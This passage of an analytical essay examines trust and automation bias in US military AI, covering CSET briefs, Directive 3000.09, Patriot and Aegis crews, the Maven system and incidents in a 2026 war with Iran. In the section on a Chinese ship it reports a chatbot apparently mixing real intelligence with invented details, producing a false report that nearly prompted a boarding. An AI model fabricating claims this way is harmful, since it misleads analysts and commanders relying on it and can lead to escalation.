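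CSET's recommendations came too late to have prompted much of this. DARPA announced its dogfighting program in 2019, and the department adopted traceability as one of its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, eight months before CSET's first recommendations. CSET may have influenced the later steps, but the Defense Science Board had made similar recommendations in 2016. Showing that CSET had influence would require an official, a budget document or a statute that cites its work as a reason for acting. Without that, the overlap is better evidence that CSET described a widely recognized problem than that it changed policy.

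### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

The department issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing and for training in what a system can and can't do. When CSET asked for training in failure modes, it was therefore asking the department to extend an existing duty for weapons to AI systems in general.

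That extension matters because the directive covers weapons but not decision support systems, which recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap and say the exemption rests on a mistaken belief that software preserves human judgment if it only advises. A decision support system can combine intercepted messages with satellite images, rank targets, estimate civilian harm and propose strike options. An officer still authorizes the attack, but the software has already influenced that decision.

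The experiments in the previous section support their diagnosis. Students with accurate gauges still followed wrong instructions from a computer that could only advise. A rule based on whether the machine or the person takes the final step does not cover this kind of error.

Their remedies are less certain to work. They want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to select targets, and to require a careful human review of every AI-generated target. Mosier's team tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their errors. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if Pentagon lawyers and compliance officers define trust, the resulting investments will mostly ensure there is someone to blame. Accountability is still valuable after a wrongful strike, but it may not help a hurried officer notice the error beforehand.

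Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training operators and commanders on how these systems fail. CSET had made nearly the same request in 2020, and the repetition suggests that the department had not yet met it for decision support.

### The 2026 acceleration strategy and AI agents

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (2026), an Air Force article by Smith, quotes his aim of "an AI-first warfighting force across all domains". The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and sets a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

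That schedule raises Roff and Danks's problem again in a different form. A commercial model may not learn while a unit uses it, but if its replacement arrives within weeks, the unit's knowledge of where the old one failed may no longer apply. The strategy leaves less time to use the results of the research CSET wanted, though it doesn't forbid that research.

The Air Force released its own data and AI strategies in April 2026, and AFMC, its materiel command, describes their purpose as becoming an "AI-first force". The service's debate about trust has since turned to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Getting leaders and operators comfortable with them will take new doctrine, training and permissions, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*

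"Comfortable" is an ambiguous goal, since an airman can be comfortable with an untrustworthy agent. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI, as Stassis reported in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (2026).

In Stassis's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), Kendall, by then out of office, argued for simulations and exercises with the drones that are to fly beside crewed fighters. This is close to Ryseff's advice, and it would help airmen find the right level of trust if the exercises included failures. If the drones always perform well, the exercises could produce the complacency that researchers have found in experienced pilots.

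Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general in charge of command-and-control programs, has suggested limiting what AI does at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that when the uses are narrow, people still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. This keeps AI out of the complex tasks where it might help most. In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Cropsey describes a longer-term vision of "high trust human machine teams" that greatly increase speed and lethality.

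Companies that sell these systems tend to see trust as something for airmen to acquire. At a conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, said that operators facing mass attacks have only seconds and must trust their equipment. Barrett reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) that Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt bases his confidence on the physics of his weapon. Physics can establish that a beam will destroy a drone, but not that the software has identified the target correctly, and the Patriot's error was misidentification.

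RAND has proposed training certificates that airmen could accumulate in AI and other advanced technology, as Stassis reported in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). These would meet CSET's 2020 request only if they taught how particular systems fail. General familiarity with AI may not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers on its advice more often than those with the least knowledge.

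In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report with funding from defense and AI companies, Daniels (2026) finds that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that troops need to trust it. He recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were not part of its training, and teaching service members to use it with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt".

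## How organizations shape trust: CSET studies and the Iran war, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, CSET researchers gave more weight to the organizations around individual operators, which decide how a system runs by default, who checks its output and how many people have time to check it. Konaev and colleagues had written the 2021 brief *Trusted Partners*, but others wrote the later studies, chiefly Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET. These studies share a subject and some evidence with *Trusted Partners* but aren't presented as a continuation of it. None of the three main briefs cites it, though the 2025 and 2026 briefs both cite the one from 2024.

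### Users, design and organizations

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace automation bias to three levels. Users bring their own experience and confidence. Designers decide how a system presents information and warnings. Organizations set doctrine, training and procedures. Because all three affect what a person notices and does, the brief concludes that a human in the loop (someone who must approve an action before it happens) can't prevent every error.

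The 2021 brief looked for the sources of trust mostly in the person and the situation. Kahn and her coauthors add the institution, but they exclude stress, workload and time pressure from their study. This is a serious omission, because they later rely on stress to explain their main naval case.

The study's example of user bias is a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while watching a movie, after ignoring several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Its example for design is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software to the plane without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people.

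### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The military case compares two air defense systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them, and both let the crew choose how much to automate.

| What the system does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
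| Identifies radar tracks itself | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| Picks out threats but leaves firing to the crew | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to react. Critics said the Army's air defense training emphasized rote drill over judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

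Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Patriot was only in semiautomatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement against a misidentified aircraft. Because a person approved the mistake, these incidents support their argument better than the shootdown of April 2, when the launchers fired without a further order.

The Navy preferred to have people make decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction and urges sailors to seek confirmation from other units.

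The Navy's worst error occurred under human control, when the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct Aegis data in July 1988. The crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck the USS *Stark* the year before.

Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against the machine, but acknowledge in an endnote that Navy researchers also blamed the Aegis display and other mental habits, such as looking for evidence that confirms a first impression. The case is therefore weak evidence that Navy doctrine had taught the crew to distrust Aegis.

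The manual is weak evidence too. The Navy issued it three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned, and its warnings may partly reflect that incident. The passage about faulty equipment also ends with an instruction to assume that a contact is an enemy when time is short and no correct reply comes back, and a crew could shoot down an airliner by following it.

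Comparing the two systems can show that technology doesn't determine how an organization uses it, since the services ran similar machines in different ways. It also provides a counterexample to the idea that human control rules out disaster. But it can't show which approach is safer, because the crews faced different threats, 15 years apart, with different numbers of people on hand, and the brief doesn't report how often each service made the right decision. A fairer test would put Patriot crews through the same simulated raids with the automatic default on and off.

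Soon after the brief appeared, the Navy made an error much like the Patriot's. In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, another cruiser with Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit the first, missed the second and targeted a third without firing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Someone or something had misidentified a friendly jet as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the carrier group's operations, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. A general preference for human decisions evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular person will intervene in time.

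### When to use a decision support system

A Patriot crew has to classify an object on a radar screen. Decision support systems deal with much vaguer questions, and their output can pass through many hands before anyone acts on it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, which Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner published in April 2025, offers commanders three criteria for deciding when to use one:

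- **Scope.** The commander should know what the system is for and where its developers tested it. A model that finds flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany or Russia. Predicting where a missile will land relies on physics, but predicting what an enemy will do involves uncertainty that no system can remove.
- **Data.** The training data should support the system's conclusions. Enemies hide and deceive, social media users may not represent a population, and there have been too few uprisings for a model to learn much about them.
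- **Human-machine interaction.** The commander should judge the person and the machine together, including how stress and existing biases affect the way that person reads the output.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raise problems under the first and last of these. A chatbot seems able to help with anything, so users may give it tasks its developers didn't test it on. It can also state falsehoods confidently and invent reasons for a recommendation. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, which supports Ryseff's doubts about explanations. They say that a tool that summarizes reports might suit a trained intelligence officer, but not a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its mistakes.

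They recommend that commanders set the time, place and conditions for using a system, and withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators should qualify on the system, and those involved in lethal decisions should take examinations. Units should be recertified often, appoint an officer for responsible AI and record incidents, some of which the military should make public. The model for these recommendations is the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last defense against missiles, which sailors may set to fire by itself only under strict conditions.

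Probasco's team offers more practical guidance than the 2021 research agenda, in which Konaev and colleagues asked how reliable a system must be before troops rely on it. The team leaves that question to the commander but provides a procedure for answering it. Neither group specifies a threshold, so a commander under pressure to use AI could follow every step of the procedure and still set one too low.

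### Maven and the claim about 20 people

The US military's best-known decision support system is the Maven Smart System. It combines data from many sensors, uses image recognition to help soldiers find targets, and routes strike requests through the chain of command for approval. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without great success. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, by 2025 it had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licenses.

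Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, say that with Maven, 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure comes from Probasco's own 2024 study of the corps. It compares staff numbers and doesn't measure which team chose its targets more accurately. It also can't isolate AI's contribution, because sensors, networks and data storage changed a great deal in those 19 years.

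If the ratio is right, each person is now responsible for about 100 times as much work. That may be fine for copying coordinates from one form to another, but it's a problem for any judgment that still needs a person's attention. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may cut too many people and too much time from decisions, because AI speeds up some steps much more than others. They also warn that officers may stop cross-checking information if they assume the system has already done it.

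The brief nevertheless argues for wider use. It proposes AI tools for supplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning air missions. Planning an air mission normally takes 72 hours, and AI could speed up steps that account for 60 of them. According to the brief, the main obstacle is that individual units keep data in their own slides and spreadsheets. It recommends that the military deploy new tools in command centers during real operations as well as exercises, so that developers can learn from how they are used. The 2025 brief had recommended starting with study and experiments in safe settings. The two approaches are compatible only if operators learn how a tool fails before they use it in a war.

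Probasco discussed AI's effect on officers themselves in an August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) describes its subject as the effect of growing AI use on military decision-making and human judgment. The July brief sets out one way the damage could occur, noting that people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on tests of critical thinking. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who dislike checking things use AI more. A more concrete worry comes from aviation. In 2009, an Air France jet crashed after its autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the plane, and analysts asked whether automation had eroded pilots' skills.

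The staffing claim suggests another possible cause of the same loss. A targeting staff of 2,000 is wasteful, but it gives many junior officers practice in finding and checking targets. If 20 people do the work, fewer officers will gain the experience to tell when the software is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this effect yet.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

These systems came into heavy use during the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Two events in the war show how much can go wrong before the final decision.

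Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the report was wrong. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo.

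The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, reports that the US military had not responded publicly by the next day. The article describes CNN's report in detail, but the newspaper has an obvious interest in American blunders. The sources agree that AI contributed to a false report and that a human review caught it.

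The chatbot's exact contribution is less clear. It may have invented the nuclear connection or misread real intelligence in a way that a careful analyst would have noticed. People familiar with the military's AI systems guessed that it was a commercial model under a new name and that it had mixed public information and internal intelligence with details it made up. Global Times names neither the model nor a vendor. The newspaper also reports a complaint on social media that the military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. The complaint cited the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion as a precedent.

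Too much trust explains this case better than bad data or time pressure. An analyst made an error of commission by accepting a machine's wrong suggestion. Wartime haste may have contributed, but there was enough time for a review to find the mistake. The case also exposes a weakness in the 2025 brief's reliance on trained intelligence officers to notice a chatbot's errors, because this error got past the analyst and reached people planning a military operation.

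Those planners may not have trusted AI at all. If nothing in the intelligence report they were given revealed the chatbot's role, they had no reason to apply whatever doubts they had about chatbots. People cannot calibrate their trust in a machine if they don't know they are relying on one. Labeling AI-assisted claims would help, as would checking them against the original intelligence before a report circulates.

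Directive 3000.09 would not have required either step, because it covers weapons and not chatbots. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list escalation among the risks of leaving decision support systems out of that policy, and an armed boarding of a Chinese ship over imaginary cargo would have been a serious escalation. The public learned of the near miss from leaks months later, although Probasco's team had urged the military to record such incidents and consider publishing them.

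### The strike on a school in Minab

The second event came in late February, when a US missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including an estimated 120 children.

Suspicion quickly fell on AI. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. The campaign also used tools from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). But Claude's use in the campaign doesn't show that it helped choose the school as a target.

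In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing said people were at fault. Sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which nobody had updated to show the school. A later Los Angeles Times report, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, identified two main failures: staff missed an intelligence analyst's note, and separate computer systems did not share information.

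On this evidence, bad data is the best explanation. The military has made this kind of mistake without modern AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps and faulty databases. Over-trust may still have played a part at Minab, but it would have been trust in an old record, whether or not it came through software.

Time pressure is harder to judge. Planners can prepare targets long before a war starts, so the rate of strikes, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, can't be used to tell how long anyone spent reviewing this one. Military Times reported that the crucial question was whether a person had verified the target, and the military had not yet given an official explanation. Records of who opened the target file, when, and what it showed them would do much to answer that question. Probasco and colleagues had recommended in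 2025 that units routinely keep such logs.

Even if humans were to blame, AI may also have contributed. If commanders used faster software to strike more targets without adding people to check them, they made it more likely that a warning would go unread, even if the software worked perfectly. That would be an organizational failure of the kind Kahn and colleagues described. Whether it happened at Minab depends on how many people reviewed the targets and what they had time to do, which remains unknown.

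The military favors using more AI to connect systems that failed to share information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar case for pooling data, which might have saved the school by putting the analyst's note next to the coordinates. But pooling would also give officers a stronger reason to believe that the system had checked everything, including records that nobody had updated.
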